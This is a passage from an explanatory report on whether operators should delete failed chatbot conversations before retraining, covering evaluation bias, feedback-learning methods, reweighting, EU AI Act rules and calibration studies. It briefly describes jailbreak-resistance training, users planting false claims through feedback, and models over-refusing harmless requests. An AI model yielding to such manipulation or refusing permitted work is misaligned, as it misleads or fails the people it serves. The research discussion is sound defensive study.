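In the journals, 94% of the published trials were positive, while the FDA considered 51% of all the trials positive. The published results also overstated how well the drugs worked. Turner and colleagues measured this by effect size, the difference between the average results on the drug and on a placebo, divided by the spread among patients. The average effect size was 0.31 in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the journals, an increase of 32%. For individual drugs, the increase ranged from 11% to 69%. The drugs still beat the placebo when all the trials were counted.

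Only part of this increase came from missing trials. In 11 cases the journal article highlighted a favourable result instead of the disappointing result for the outcome the trial was designed to measure. If the journals had reported every published trial as the FDA judged it, 37 of the 51 (73%) would have been positive. By the FDA's figures, the average effect size was 0.37 in the published trials and 0.15 in the unpublished ones. Non-publication alone therefore raised the apparent effect from 0.31 to 0.37, and the way the journals presented the published trials accounts for the rest. Pruning resembles non-publication, while presenting a disappointing trial as a success is more like editing a transcript so that a lost argument looks like a win.

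The selection here was milder than in the example of the 1,000 disputes. Of the positive trials, 97% were published, compared with 39% of the others, a ratio of 2.5 instead of 5. Trial size doesn't explain the difference, since the median was 153 patients in published trials and 146 in unpublished ones. Turner and colleagues could not determine whether companies had failed to submit the results, journals had rejected them, or both. A chatbot company could similarly end up with an unwritten deletion rule if several teams each removed the conversations they found embarrassing.

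The comparison is limited as evidence about AI. The people misled by the journals were averaging published numbers, whereas a language model starts with knowledge from other sources and generalises in ways that are hard to predict. Still, the trials show that selecting results by outcome can substantially distort a record kept by professionals, and that its readers may be unable to tell.

### When the pruned logs are also the test

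Turner and colleagues needed the FDA's files to find the trials missing from the journals. Those files existed because companies had to register their trials before anyone knew the results. An operator who prunes the logs and then uses part of what remains as a test has no such independent record.

In the example of the 1,000 disputes, suppose the operator holds out 68 of the 680 remaining disputes to check the model's confidence, and the old model was right in 60 of them. If the retrained model assigns an 88% probability to being right in a dispute, it will look almost perfectly calibrated on this test. If it is still right in only 60% of its disputes with real users, it is overconfident by 28 percentage points. Asking the retrained model the held-out questions doesn't solve the problem, because the deleted conversations contained the questions that the old model got wrong.

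Deleting by prompt can also make test scores misleading, even though it leaves p(y | x) intact. Suppose 500 of the disputes are about dates, where the model is right 90% of the time, and 500 are about drug doses, where it is right 30% of the time. If the operator deletes all the conversations about drug doses, the model will score 90% on a test drawn from the rest, although it is right in only 60% of all the disputes. Medical researchers face a related problem when they can score a diagnostic model only on patients with recorded outcomes. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) simulates several versions of this problem, including one in which recorded outcomes come mostly from easy cases, which are also overrepresented in pruned logs.

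Operators can prune their training data and still avoid this second harm if they test the model on separate data. In *CARE*, Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026) describe how the Chinese company Meituan trained a customer-service model for its food-delivery business. They tested each version on 559 simulated cases generated from the company's written policies, and never used the failures they trained on as test cases. When they inspected live conversations, they divided the number of confirmed failures by the total number of conversations in the period, including those they hadn't examined closely. The resulting failure rate is a minimum, as they acknowledge, but deleting awkward cases can't lower it.

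Testing a model on pruned data can also hide a failure that the operator has never seen. In *A Tutorial on Cognitive Biases in Agentic AI-Driven 6G Autonomous Networks*, Chergui, Rezazadeh and colleagues (2025) discuss software that adjusts a mobile phone network. They argue that if engineers train it only on settings that worked well enough to stay in use, it will ignore how settings fail and overestimate how robust its choices are. A driving model trained on recordings without crashes has a similar gap in its data. Chergui and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs of successes and failures, but they don't test how retraining on such logs affects a model.

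### Untouched logs are skewed too

Defenders of pruning can object that the full logs were never an accurate sample. Some users notice a mistake and leave without comment, others argue only about subjects they know well, and many opt out of having their conversations used for training. Knapp (2019) argues in *Almost All Missing Data Are MNAR* that nearly all missing data are missing not at random, and chatbot logs are unlikely to be an exception. If the full logs already give a wrong picture of how often the model is right, an operator who keeps them avoids the bias from deletion but still trains on biased data.

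That is a good reason not to treat untouched logs as the truth, but it doesn't make pruning harmless. The two biases multiply, and the result depends on their directions. Suppose the 400 losses in the example are only half the real number, because another 400 users noticed an error and closed the window. The model was then right in 600 of 1,400 cases, or 43%. That rate is 60% in the full logs and 88% after 80% of the recorded losses are deleted, about twice the true figure.

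The biases can also cancel. Suppose instead that half of the users who doubted a correct answer looked it up and never raised the matter. The model was then right in 1,200 of 1,600 cases, or 75%. In the full logs, the figure is again 60%, and deleting half of the losses would raise it to 75%. But an operator who deleted whatever was embarrassing would reach the right figure only by luck, because choosing the right amount to delete requires knowing how many users stayed silent. The operator might learn this by surveying users or paying people to check a random sample of answers.

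The full logs also give a reasonable forecast of what will happen the next time a user objects, though they may be a poor estimate of how often the model is right in general. The same kinds of people will be using the product, with the same habits of arguing or giving up. If the model won 60% of the disputes that users started last month, it will probably win about 60% next month, unless the model or its users change. When a model has to decide whether to concede, that rate is more useful than its general accuracy.

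### The missing experiment

To test this directly, researchers would delete the arguments a model lost from its own logs, retrain the model, and compare it with a copy trained on the full logs. A search found no published experiment of this kind. The studies of coding models described earlier compared filtered with unfiltered training data, but they measured how many tasks the models completed, not whether the models could tell when they were wrong.

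The closest deployed case the search found is Meituan's. Jiang and colleagues trained the first version of their model, starting from Google's open model Gemma-4-31B, on customer-service conversations handled by the system it was meant to replace, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. A screening model classified each conversation as having no problem, having a problem or being unclear, and only those with no problem went into the training data. The screening checked for mistakes such as telling a customer that the agent had contacted the courier when it hadn't. Low customer satisfaction was not enough to exclude a conversation.

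The trained model passed 93.0% of the simulated cases, up from 79.0% for the original Gemma. But inspectors, who also checked the intermediate steps, confirmed failures in 6.42% of its conversations, compared with 5.59% for the original and 4.60% for GPT-5.4. Jiang and colleagues conclude that imitating past conversations taught the model the company's procedures but not how to avoid "the errors that appear only once it acts on its own".

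That is only weak evidence for the case against pruning. The gap between the trained and original models is about five of the 559 cases, which could be chance. The conversations came from a different model, so the trained model wasn't learning a false account of its own record. There was also no copy trained on unscreened conversations, and such a copy might have done worse.

A proper test would need at least three copies of the same model. Researchers would train one on the full logs, one on logs without the arguments the model had lost, and one on logs with the same number of disputes deleted at random. The third copy would let them separate the bias from the effect of having less training data. They would then compare how confident each copy was, and how readily it conceded, in new, unfiltered disputes.

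## The case for keeping failures and marking them as failures

Supporters of removal worry that a model will imitate its failures, while critics worry that it will never see them. An operator can address both concerns by keeping a failed reply in the training data but not training the model to imitate the mistakes in it. In the exchange about 1900, the operator could train the chatbot to imitate its concession and keep its false claim only as context. Slinko and colleagues did this with failed coding runs, keeping the harmful steps as context without training the model to imitate them, and their model fixed more bugs than one trained only on successful runs.

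The operator could also use the false claim as a negative example, training the model to be less likely to repeat it. That requires a way to identify the bad reply and usually a better one to replace it. Several recent methods get both from the conversation.

### Turning complaints into training data

In WildFeedback, a set of 88,920 conversations drawn from WildChat, an automated labeller found dissatisfaction in about 12% and satisfaction in 5%. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DRIFT*, designed a training method around the complaints. For each reply that a user disliked, the model in training read the whole conversation, including the complaint, and wrote a new reply. The new reply became the preferred half of a pair and the disliked one became the rejected half. Training then widened the margin between them, as in Jin and colleagues' rewriting method:

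margin = β × [log(p(new) ÷ p₀(new)) − log(p(old) ÷ p₀(old))]

Here p is the probability that the model gives a reply, p₀ is the probability that a frozen copy gives it, and β is a constant. After each round, the updated model wrote new replies and the process repeated.

Real failures are useful here because each update depends on the difference between the two replies. If the model writes both, they become more alike as it improves and the update shrinks towards zero, whereas a failed reply from the logs stays as bad as it was.

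Wang and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5 models using WildBench, a set of difficult requests from real users. With about 11,000 disliked replies, the 7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 48.66 to 51.69 after two rounds. They also compared three methods on about 4,000 examples each.

| Preferred reply | Rejected reply | WildBench score after two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| The model's new reply | A real reply that a user disliked | 51.06 |
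| The model's new reply | Another reply by the model | 48.94 |
| A real reply that satisfied a user | The model's new reply | 37.86 |

SPIN, the method in the bottom row, is the closest to what an operator does by keeping only successes, but its result exaggerates the harm from deletion. The satisfying replies came from ChatGPT, and SPIN penalised the model's own replies even where they may have been better. Real failures also weren't always more useful. On AlpacaEval, the larger 14-billion-parameter model did slightly better after two rounds when it had written both replies (48.3% against 46.8%).

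Much of the smaller model's gain on AlpacaEval came from a preliminary step, in which Wang and colleagues trained it on 491 conversations where a user was dissatisfied with a ChatGPT response but satisfied with the revision. This step raised the model's win rate from 37.7% to 42.7%, and the main method then raised it to 46.6%. The preliminary step barely changed the WildBench score. An operator who deleted every conversation containing a complaint would have lost all of these conversations.

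### Rereading a reply in hindsight

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, do without a second reply. Their method is a form of self-distillation, which trains a model to match what it would itself produce with extra information. Here the extra information is the user's next message. The model rereads the original request with that message attached, and the method compares how likely each word of the old reply is with and without it:

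signal for a word = log p(word | request, next message, earlier words) − log p(word | request, earlier words)

In one example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user objects to the extra words. Suppose the model had an 80% chance of continuing after "YES", but only a 10% chance when given the objection. The signal for continuing is log(0.1 ÷ 0.8), or about −2.1, so training makes the continuation less likely. Training can still leave the "YES" intact, because the method scores each word separately.

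Kleine Buening and colleagues trained several small models on 14,000 WildFeedback conversations. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 improved on all five of their main measures, including AlpacaEval, where its score rose from 49.3% to 51.9%. The 4-billion-parameter version's AlpacaEval score rose from 37.9% to 46.1%, but its score on hard mathematics and coding questions fell from 9.0 to 7.8. When they trained the smaller model to imitate the replies in the same conversations, its AlpacaEval score fell to 18.9%.

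The same logs helped or harmed the model depending on how the researchers used them. Some of the harm came from the age of the replies, which GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had written. The researchers also didn't train a model to imitate only the replies users had liked, so the result is evidence against imitating every reply but barely weakens the case for deletion.

### Which complaints are corrections

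One message can contain several kinds of feedback. A user might correct a fact, ask for an analogy about kitchens, and request an unrelated poem. If the operator treats all of this as evidence of failure, the model may start mentioning kitchens in other explanations.

In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) had a model split each feedback message into parts and compare each part with the original request. They called a part a "Fix" if every fully correct reply had to include the requested change, and used self-distillation on Fixes to change the model's default behaviour. They called it a "Spec" if the change was compatible with the original request but optional, such as adding an analogy. They used Specs to train a second component, which reads a finished reply and either leaves it alone or recommends a revision. They called unrelated, unclear or conflicting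 parts "Null" and did not train on them.

On MemoryBench, which tests learning from simulated users, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored 49.17 before training and 49.56 after ordinary self-distillation. It scored 51.88 when it learned only from Fixes, and 55.85 with the second component added. The second component lets the model revise its answer, so the last score partly reflects extra work on each reply.

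Li and colleagues judged feedback from real users fully usable in 50.4% of tasks, compared with 97.0% for simulated users. After training on real feedback, a 14-billion-parameter Ministral model gained about 4 points on an instruction-following test and 2.5 on AlpacaEval, but its score on a test of knowledge and reasoning hardly changed.

### Practising recovery

A failure can also serve as a starting point for training. In *Self-ReSET*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models that write out their reasoning before answering. A second model checked the reasoning as it appeared. When it flagged two consecutive words or word fragments as unsafe, the researchers cut the text at the first of them and stored what came before, together with the original request. They later made the model continue from that point and rewarded it if it ended with a safe answer. On harmless requests, they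 rewarded it only if it also didn't refuse.

The table gives results for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3. The attacks are prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection of requests disguised to get past a model's safety training.

| Training | Attacks resisted | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| None of the methods below | 56.0% | 98.8% |
| Imitating safe reasoning (STAR-1) | 75.0% | 87.6% |
| Reinforcement learning from the original request | 82.8% | 98.5% |
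| Reinforcement learning with some fixed unsafe openings | 80.2% | 96.2% |
| Reinforcement learning from the model's own unsafe openings | 95.1% | 96.4% |

The model that imitated only safe reasoning resembles one trained on pruned logs, although its examples came from outside its own record. It resisted fewer attacks than the other trained models and refused more harmless requests. But the benefit of using a model's own failures varied. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters resisted 94.6% of the attacks when trained with its own failures and 93.0% when trained with the fixed openings.

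These failures occurred on training prompts, not in conversations with the public. An operator could take starting points from its logs in the same way, but old ones might become less useful. Zhang and colleagues discarded their oldest failures as new ones arrived, because a model's mistakes change as it learns. DRIFT worked even with another company's old failures, so using recent failures may matter more for practising recovery than for choosing between two finished replies.

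### Giving the surviving failures more weight

An operator who has already deleted some failures can partly correct for it with inverse-probability weighting, which counts each surviving case 1 ÷ s times, where s is the probability that it was kept. In the example of the 1,000 disputes, the operator kept all 600 that the model won and a random fifth of the 400 that it lost. Each win has a weight of 1, and each of the 80 surviving losses has a weight of 1 ÷ 0.2, or 5. The 80 losses therefore count as 400, and the estimated success rate is 600 ÷ (600 + 400), or 60%, instead of the 88% in the pruned logs.

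Weighting each surviving case by 1 ÷ s, where s is its probability of being kept, corrects for deletion on average. The case survives a fraction s of the time and counts 1 ÷ s times when it does, so its average count is s × (1 ÷ s) = 1. In training, the operator multiplies each example's contribution to the update by its weight.

The correction becomes less precise as the operator deletes more. If each loss had a 1% chance of surviving, about four would remain, each with a weight of 100. The number could easily be two or six by chance, which would make the estimated success rate 75% or 50%.

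Weighting also restores the wrong answers to their original share of the data, so a model trained to imitate the weighted logs would learn the false claims about as well as if nobody had deleted anything. The weights are more useful for teaching a model how often it is right, or for measuring its record. An operator could also apply them to failures used as rejected replies, so that the model is trained to avoid each kind of mistake in proportion to how often it occurs.

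No weight can restore a kind of conversation that the operator has deleted entirely. Suppose 320 of the 400 lost disputes were embarrassing and 80 were dull, and the operator deleted all the embarrassing ones. A fifth of the losses survive, as before, and a weight of 5 still gives a success rate of 60%, but the 80 dull disputes now represent all 400. The weight is 1 divided by the probability that a dispute was kept. For the embarrassing disputes that probability was zero, so the weight is undefined, and there are none left to apply it to. Nor can anyone tell from the remaining logs how many were deleted, because the logs would be identical if the number were 32,000 instead of 320.

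Li and colleagues faced a related problem because GPT models had written the replies in their real-user data. An exact correction would have required the probabilities those models assigned to the replies. The logs don't contain those probabilities, so they trained without the correction. They prove that the resulting error is small if the logged text closely resembles what their own model would write.

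### What to save before deleting anything

An operator should therefore record each deletion rule when it comes into use, along with its dates, how many conversations of each kind it removed, and the probability that a conversation of each kind was kept. These details may be impossible to reconstruct later, especially if a classifier made the decisions and the operator has since replaced it. With the counts alone, the operator could correct the overall success rate in the example, but couldn't learn what the users had argued about or how they had won.

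To correct for deleted conversations by weighting the ones that remain, the operator needs a random sample that it sets aside before any filter runs. If it exempts 5% of all disputes from deletion, about 16 of the 320 embarrassing ones will remain. Each had a 0.05 probability of being kept, so each gets a weight of 20, and together they represent all 320. The operator can also use the sample to test the retrained model fairly, as long as it doesn't train on the same conversations. The sample has to be large enough, because with 50 disputes the estimated success rate would typically be off by about 7 percentage points, compared with about 0.7 for 5,000 disputes.

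Keeping deleted conversations in a restricted archive lets the operator undo a bad deletion rule. If a filter that searched for apologies turns out to have removed thousands of justified concessions, the operator can restore them. The operator can also use archived failures as rejected replies in preference training or as test cases. Only a few people should have access to the archive, and the software that assembles examples for imitation should not be able to read it.

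### When the label is wrong

An operator's mistakes do more harm when it marks failures than when it deletes them. Deleting a good reply by mistake removes one training example, but marking it as a failure trains the model away from a good answer. This could happen with the user who insisted that 2000 was not a leap year. A model that rereads its correct answer alongside that objection may assign the answer a lower probability, and self-distillation would then train the model to give that answer less often.

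Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't by itself distinguish honest from hostile feedback. They show that, under idealised assumptions, it trains the model towards whatever the user wants. In one experiment, a simulated user preferred short, casual replies for 250 interactions and then demanded the opposite, and the model soon adapted. This flexibility is useful for style, but it could also let users train a model to abandon facts by arguing with it. Wang and colleagues report that models trained with DRIFT were no more toxic and no easier to jailbreak than the baselines, but those tests don't measure whether users can plant false claims.

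Irrelevant feedback is less of a problem. Kleine Buening and colleagues found signals close to zero when a user changed the subject. They also trained the larger Qwen3 on random WildChat conversations, unfiltered for useful feedback. Its AlpacaEval score still rose from 49.3% to 50.7%, though its score on hard mathematics and coding questions fell by 0.6 points.

Feedback that is relevant but false needs an outside check, such as a reference work, a software test or a filter for users who repeatedly mislead the model. Deletion needs the same check, because deleting replies that users complain about would also remove the correct answer about 2000. If no check is available, it is probably safest to keep the disputed reply as context without rewarding or penalising it.

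Even accurate penalties can overcorrect. Lowering the probability of one reply raises the probability of others, which may be no better. When Li and colleagues trained their second component only on replies that needed changes, the Ministral model's instruction-following score fell from 69.7 to 57.6, below its score of about 66 before any training.

The usual remedy for overcorrection is to train on examples of when not to change, as Zhang and colleagues did by including harmless requests. DRIFT limits overcorrection by measuring changes against a frozen copy of the model. Operators also use penalties, and Cursor now trains on one type of failed run as a negative example instead of discarding it.

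### Archives and personal data

An archive of deleted conversations may contain what users most want erased, and a thief or a court could obtain it. The operator can reduce the risk by removing names and other identifying details, setting an expiry date and honouring requests for erasure, while keeping an anonymous count of what it erased. But removing names doesn't always make a conversation anonymous, because people often identify themselves indirectly, through a job or an illness.

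Erasure requests will also leave gaps in the archive but, like many other deletions for privacy, they should cause little bias.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act has a rule for systems that learn from their own output, but it covers only "high-risk" systems. These include systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, and some systems in products already regulated under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. The law firm CMS classes chatbots as limited-risk, where the main duty is to tell people they are talking to an AI. A chatbot that screened job applicants could still count as high-risk.

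Article 15(4) of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release to remove or reduce as far as possible the risk that possibly biased outputs will shape later inputs. They must also address any such feedback loops with suitable measures. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes feedback loops as one cause of distribution shift, a mismatch between the data a model learned from and the data it later receives.

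Article 15(4) doesn't specify whether operators should delete, mark or reweight failures. An operator could cite it to justify removing biased replies before retraining, and a critic could use it to oppose a deletion rule that biases the model. Article 15(5) calls for measures against data poisoning where appropriate, which could include screening hostile feedback.

The Act's rules on logs support keeping a record separate from the training data. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, high-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems work. Under the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data-protection law, provides otherwise. The European Commission's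 *Article 26* page gives the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use a system. So an operator could remove a conversation from its training data but still have to keep a log of it. That log might not include the conversation's full text, because for most systems Article 12 states what the logs are for without listing their contents.

None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. The law firm Cooley reports that the regulation came into force on 27 July 2026. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's page on *Article 26*, the new dates also apply to deployers' duties.

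The same regulation lets the EU's AI Office order operators under its supervision to retain the data it needs to check their compliance. High-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin will be exempt unless their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. If a provider retrains its model every few weeks, the exemption will depend largely on whether retraining counts as a significant design change.

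## Whether removal makes a model overconfident

If a model learned from pruned logs that it wins 88% of its disputes when it wins only 60%, it would be overconfident. The closest tests of this prediction used a small model trained to state its confidence and driving software trained almost entirely on trips that ended safely. Ordinary training already makes chatbots overconfident, so operators also need to know how much more overconfident pruning could make them.

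### Calibration, discrimination and forecasting

Researchers usually measure calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy, with expected calibration error. They group answers by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. An error of 0.20 means confidence differs from accuracy by 20 percentage points on average.

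Discrimination is whether a model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. Its usual measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Suppose a chatbot gets 600 of 1,000 questions right and states 60% confidence every time. Its calibration is perfect, but its AUROC is 0.5, so users can't tell from its stated confidence which 400 answers are wrong. If it instead states 99% for every right answer and 98% for every wrong one, its AUROC is 1, but it is badly overconfident.

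Forecasting how a situation will end is a separate ability, so a chatbot could be well calibrated on trivia and still expect most arguments with users to end in its favour.

### Teaching a model to state its confidence

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) compared confidence training with and without the failures of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google. When Cacioli asked the model trivia questions and told it to add a confidence percentage, it stated near-maximum confidence 97.7% of the time, although only 57.2% of its answers were right. Its AUROC was 0.554, where 0.5 is chance.

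To make training examples, Cacioli had the model answer 2,000 other questions ten times each and converted the number of right answers to each question into a confidence target. Each example paired the model's most common answer with that target. Cacioli's preregistered plan included a filter that kept only the questions whose most common answer was correct, to avoid teaching the model wrong answers. This is also the main argument for pruning.

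The filter kept 1,107 of the 2,000 questions and removed nearly every example of low confidence. Training on the remaining questions lowered the model's AUROC on 1,000 new questions from 0.554 to 0.509, barely better than guessing. When Cacioli trained on all 2,000 questions instead, the AUROC rose to 0.774.

| Right answers out of ten | Confidence target | Questions without the filter | Questions with the filter |
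|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 963 | 963 |
| 1 to 9 | 15% to 90% | 308 | 144 |
| 0 | 5% | 729 | 0 |

With the filter, 87% of the training targets were a confidence of 95%, so the model could do well in training by stating 95% for every question. Without the filter, more than a third of the targets were 5%, so the model had to learn to tell the questions apart.

Cacioli also trained a copy on the same answers with the targets shuffled among the questions. Its AUROC was 0.501, so the improvement came from correct targets, not from practice at stating percentages. Cacioli did not train a copy on 1,107 questions chosen at random, so the smaller training set may have contributed to the filtered model's failure.

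The filter didn't protect accuracy either. Accuracy fell by 7.6 points with the filter and 7.5 points without it, so training on the 893 questions with wrong answers did no visible extra harm.

The filtered model stated near-maximum confidence on 98.4% of questions, up from 97.7%. Its confidence had almost no room to rise, and the filter mainly kept training from lowering it.

The unfiltered model was still poorly calibrated. Its confidence was 5% on 494 questions and 95% on 498, with almost nothing in between. Its answers were right 77% of the time at 95% confidence and 22% of the time at 5%, so it was off by about 18 points in each direction. It also did worse on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam outside its training, where its AUROC rose only from 0.535 to 0.616. Cacioli ran each version once, on one small model, and hadn't registered the second run in advance.

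The filter closely resembles a rule that deletes whatever a model got wrong, but the training data is less like chat logs because every example carried a confidence figure based on repeated testing. In ordinary conversations, a model expresses confidence through its wording, which pruning would affect indirectly. Suppose a chatbot hedges in 30% of its 600 right answers and 60% of its 400 wrong ones, or 42% of all answers. If the operator deletes 80% of the wrong answers, the share of remaining answers with hedges falls to 34%. The change is milder than in Cacioli's experiment because some right answers contain hedges too.

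### Driving models that rarely saw a crash

*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) tests forecasts of how events will end. A driving world model generates video of what would happen next if a car followed a given path, so that planning software can compare paths. These models learn mostly from recordings in which the driver avoided a crash, even when the situation looked dangerous.

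Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison tested two existing models, Vista and GEM, on 100 recordings of real crashes. They gave each model one frame from between two seconds and half a second before impact, along with the car's actual path from that point. The models seldom generated a crash from any starting point. The researchers then trained a new model on accident videos as well as routine driving.

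| Model | Generated a crash half a second before a real one | Generated a crash in routine driving |
|---|---|---|
| Vista | 9% | 2% |
| GEM | 12% | 2% |
| New model, trained partly on accidents | 86% | 8% |

The routine clips in the table came from the same collection as the accident videos. Every model had a false-alarm rate of 1% or less on a second set of routine clips, which came from a different collection.

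When Vista and GEM avoided a crash, the generated videos often showed the car slowing down or leaving the path the researchers had specified. In other videos, the gap to the next vehicle stopped shrinking, or that vehicle vanished.

These errors affected decisions. In six trials, the researchers pulled a pedestrian dummy across the path of a van. They then used each model's videos to choose between braking and continuing. At 30 moments when the van needed to brake, they chose braking every time with the new model's videos and 30% of the time with Vista's. At 30 earlier moments, when braking was unnecessary, they chose it three times with the new model's videos and never with Vista's.

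The accident videos may not explain the whole difference. The new model's training also put extra weight on nearby road users and used other videos from the same collection as the test crashes. The researchers didn't train a copy of the new model without the accident videos, which would have isolated the videos' effect.

The new model may also predict too many crashes. Crashes made up 41% of its training clips, far more than their share of real driving. The false-alarm tests used routine driving instead of near misses, so a model that generated a crash in every near miss could have scored well on both tests.

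This study is less directly comparable to deleting conversations than Cacioli's, since nobody deleted the crashes and the models generate video, but the gap in the data is similar. A chatbot trained on logs without the arguments it lost would have seen objections only in conversations where the user turned out to be wrong or gave up.

### Overconfidence without pruning

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six open models before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. On average, the tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 points but also raised calibration error by 13.1 points. Putting the questions in a chat format added another 2.7 points of calibration error.

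One of the six was Gemma 3 4B, the model Cacioli used. Its calibration error, measured from the probabilities it assigned to the answer options, rose from 0.062 to 0.421, so it was badly overconfident before Cacioli filtered anything. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked it to state its confidence as a percentage instead, it was poorly calibrated even before instruction tuning.

*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports a similar change on 22,267 factual questions. The untuned models each made only 38 to 104 high-confidence errors. Post-training, which includes instruction tuning, raised calibration error as much as 15.5-fold, from 0.017 to 0.264 in one model.

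One likely cause of overconfidence is that most benchmarks give "I don't know" a zero, the same score as a wrong answer. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that training a model to score well on them rewards guessing. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that models were more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own than when a user supplied it. The difference averaged 16 to 27 points, depending on the confidence measure.

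Training a model on its own answers can add to the problem. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) tested three methods of self-improvement and found that overconfidence grew over successive rounds. Sumit and colleagues started with a calibrated model, Qwen3-1.7B, and trained it on its own unpruned trivia answers. After five rounds, it was overconfident by 4.9 points on a separate multiple-choice test, although its accuracy and AUROC had hardly changed. Its accuracy on the fifth of questions where it was most confident fell from 86.7% to 80.0%.

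Further training doesn't always have this effect. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tested supervised fine-tuning in 216 combinations that varied in model, task and confidence measure. Calibration got worse in 112 and better in 104. An operator who finds a model overconfident after retraining therefore can't assume that pruning was the cause.

### How much pruning could add

The effect probably depends on how confident the model was initially. Before calibration, Sumit and colleagues' model had an average confidence of 96%, and five rounds of self-training raised its calibration error by only 0.015. The larger shift of 4.9 points appeared only when they applied a correction that had calibrated the original model. An operator whose model is already near maximum confidence may see little increase after pruning, while one who has carefully calibrated a model could see a larger one.

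Sumit and colleagues also ran a test that comes close to measuring the effect of pruning. In each round, they kept the half of the answers in which the model was most confident, and compared this with keeping a random half. After five rounds, the model trained on confident answers was overconfident by 4.6 points, while the model trained on random halves was underconfident by 0.3 points on average. The AUROC was about the same under both methods, so selecting confident answers raised the model's confidence without making it noticeably better or worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

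That result comes from a single run, and Sumit and colleagues didn't test a filter for correctness. Their rule is closer to an operator's deletion of answers that sound hesitant than to the deletion of lost arguments. Still, the increase of about five points is the best available estimate of what selection might add to a calibrated model. It is roughly a third of the average increase that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues attributed to instruction tuning, although the two studies used different measures.

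Pruning could do more harm by making overconfidence harder to correct, as Cacioli's filter did. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, explain why reinforcement learning may not solve this. Suppose a model chooses among several confidence values, and training rewards it for choosing accurately. The push towards a particular value is

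p × (r − R)

Here p is the probability that the model states that value, r is the average reward for stating it, and R is the average reward over all values. For the same difference between r and R, the push is a hundredth as strong if a model states 20% confidence once in 1,000 answers as it is if the model does so once in ten. The three open models that Wang and colleagues examined stated less than 50% confidence in fewer than 5% of their responses. If pruning made such statements rarer, the model would relearn them more slowly.

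### Training confidence separately

An operator could prune the logs and then train the model's confidence on test questions with known answers. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, provide the best evidence that this could work. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on correct answers to seven sets of questions. They also trained it to judge whether its own answers were correct, using both right and wrong answers.

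The model's average calibration error fell from 0.163 to 0.034, and its AUROC rose from 0.806 to 0.879. Accuracy also rose, from 78% to 82%. A model can therefore learn to recognise its wrong answers without learning to imitate them. For four of the seven sets, Xie and colleagues also trained on the correct labels for the original questions, including those the model had got wrong. Reinforcement learning on the same data lowered the calibration error only to 0.135 and barely changed the AUROC.

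The better calibration made the model's confidence useful for deciding when to consult documents. Xie and colleagues let the model consult them when its confidence in a trivia answer fell below a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 0.7, the retrained model consulted documents for 58% of questions and achieved 95% of the accuracy gain it would have got from consulting them for every question. The original model's confidence was almost always close to 0 or 1, so raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 only increased the share of questions for which it consulted documents from 25% to 31%.

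Confidence training doesn't always carry over to new subjects. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems, using all of the model's attempts to teach it confidence but only the correct ones to teach it reasoning.

| Test | Calibration error before and after | AUROC before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.344 → 0.142 | 0.719 → 0.799 |
| Other subjects | 0.469 → 0.255 | 0.657 → 0.612 |

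In other subjects, the model's average confidence became more realistic, but its confidence became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. When Wang and colleagues then added reinforcement learning that rewarded accurate confidence, the AUROC, which measures this separation, ended between 0.630 and 0.739 in those subjects, depending on the method.

An easier option is to rescale the model's confidence after training. Sumit and colleagues did this with a single number per round, which they chose without knowing the right answers. For all but one of their training methods, the calibration error was within 0.010 of the error they got using the answers. *Beyond Accuracy* also found that calibrating a model after self-improvement removed much of the error. But rescaling generally can't restore a lost ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, because it adjusts the confidence of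 both.

None of these studies repaired a model trained on pruned conversations, and they mostly tested models on exam or trivia questions. Such questions could teach a chatbot how often it is right about history or arithmetic, but not how often it is right when a user objects. To teach that, an operator would need unfiltered disputes with a reliable record of who was right. The operator would probably also need to repeat the training after each update on pruned logs, since the update could undo it.

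## Whether removal makes a model more yielding or more stubborn

An overconfident model may be harder to argue with, but how readily a model gives way also depends on the arguments in its training data, and deleting conversations can make it more yielding or more stubborn.

### Four rules applied to the same disputes

Suppose that in the example of the 1,000 disputes, the model held firm in 480 of the 600 where it was right and yielded in the other 120. In the 400 where it was wrong, it held firm in 160 and yielded in 240. Overall, it held firm in 64% of the disputes. The table shows how four deletion rules would change the logs.

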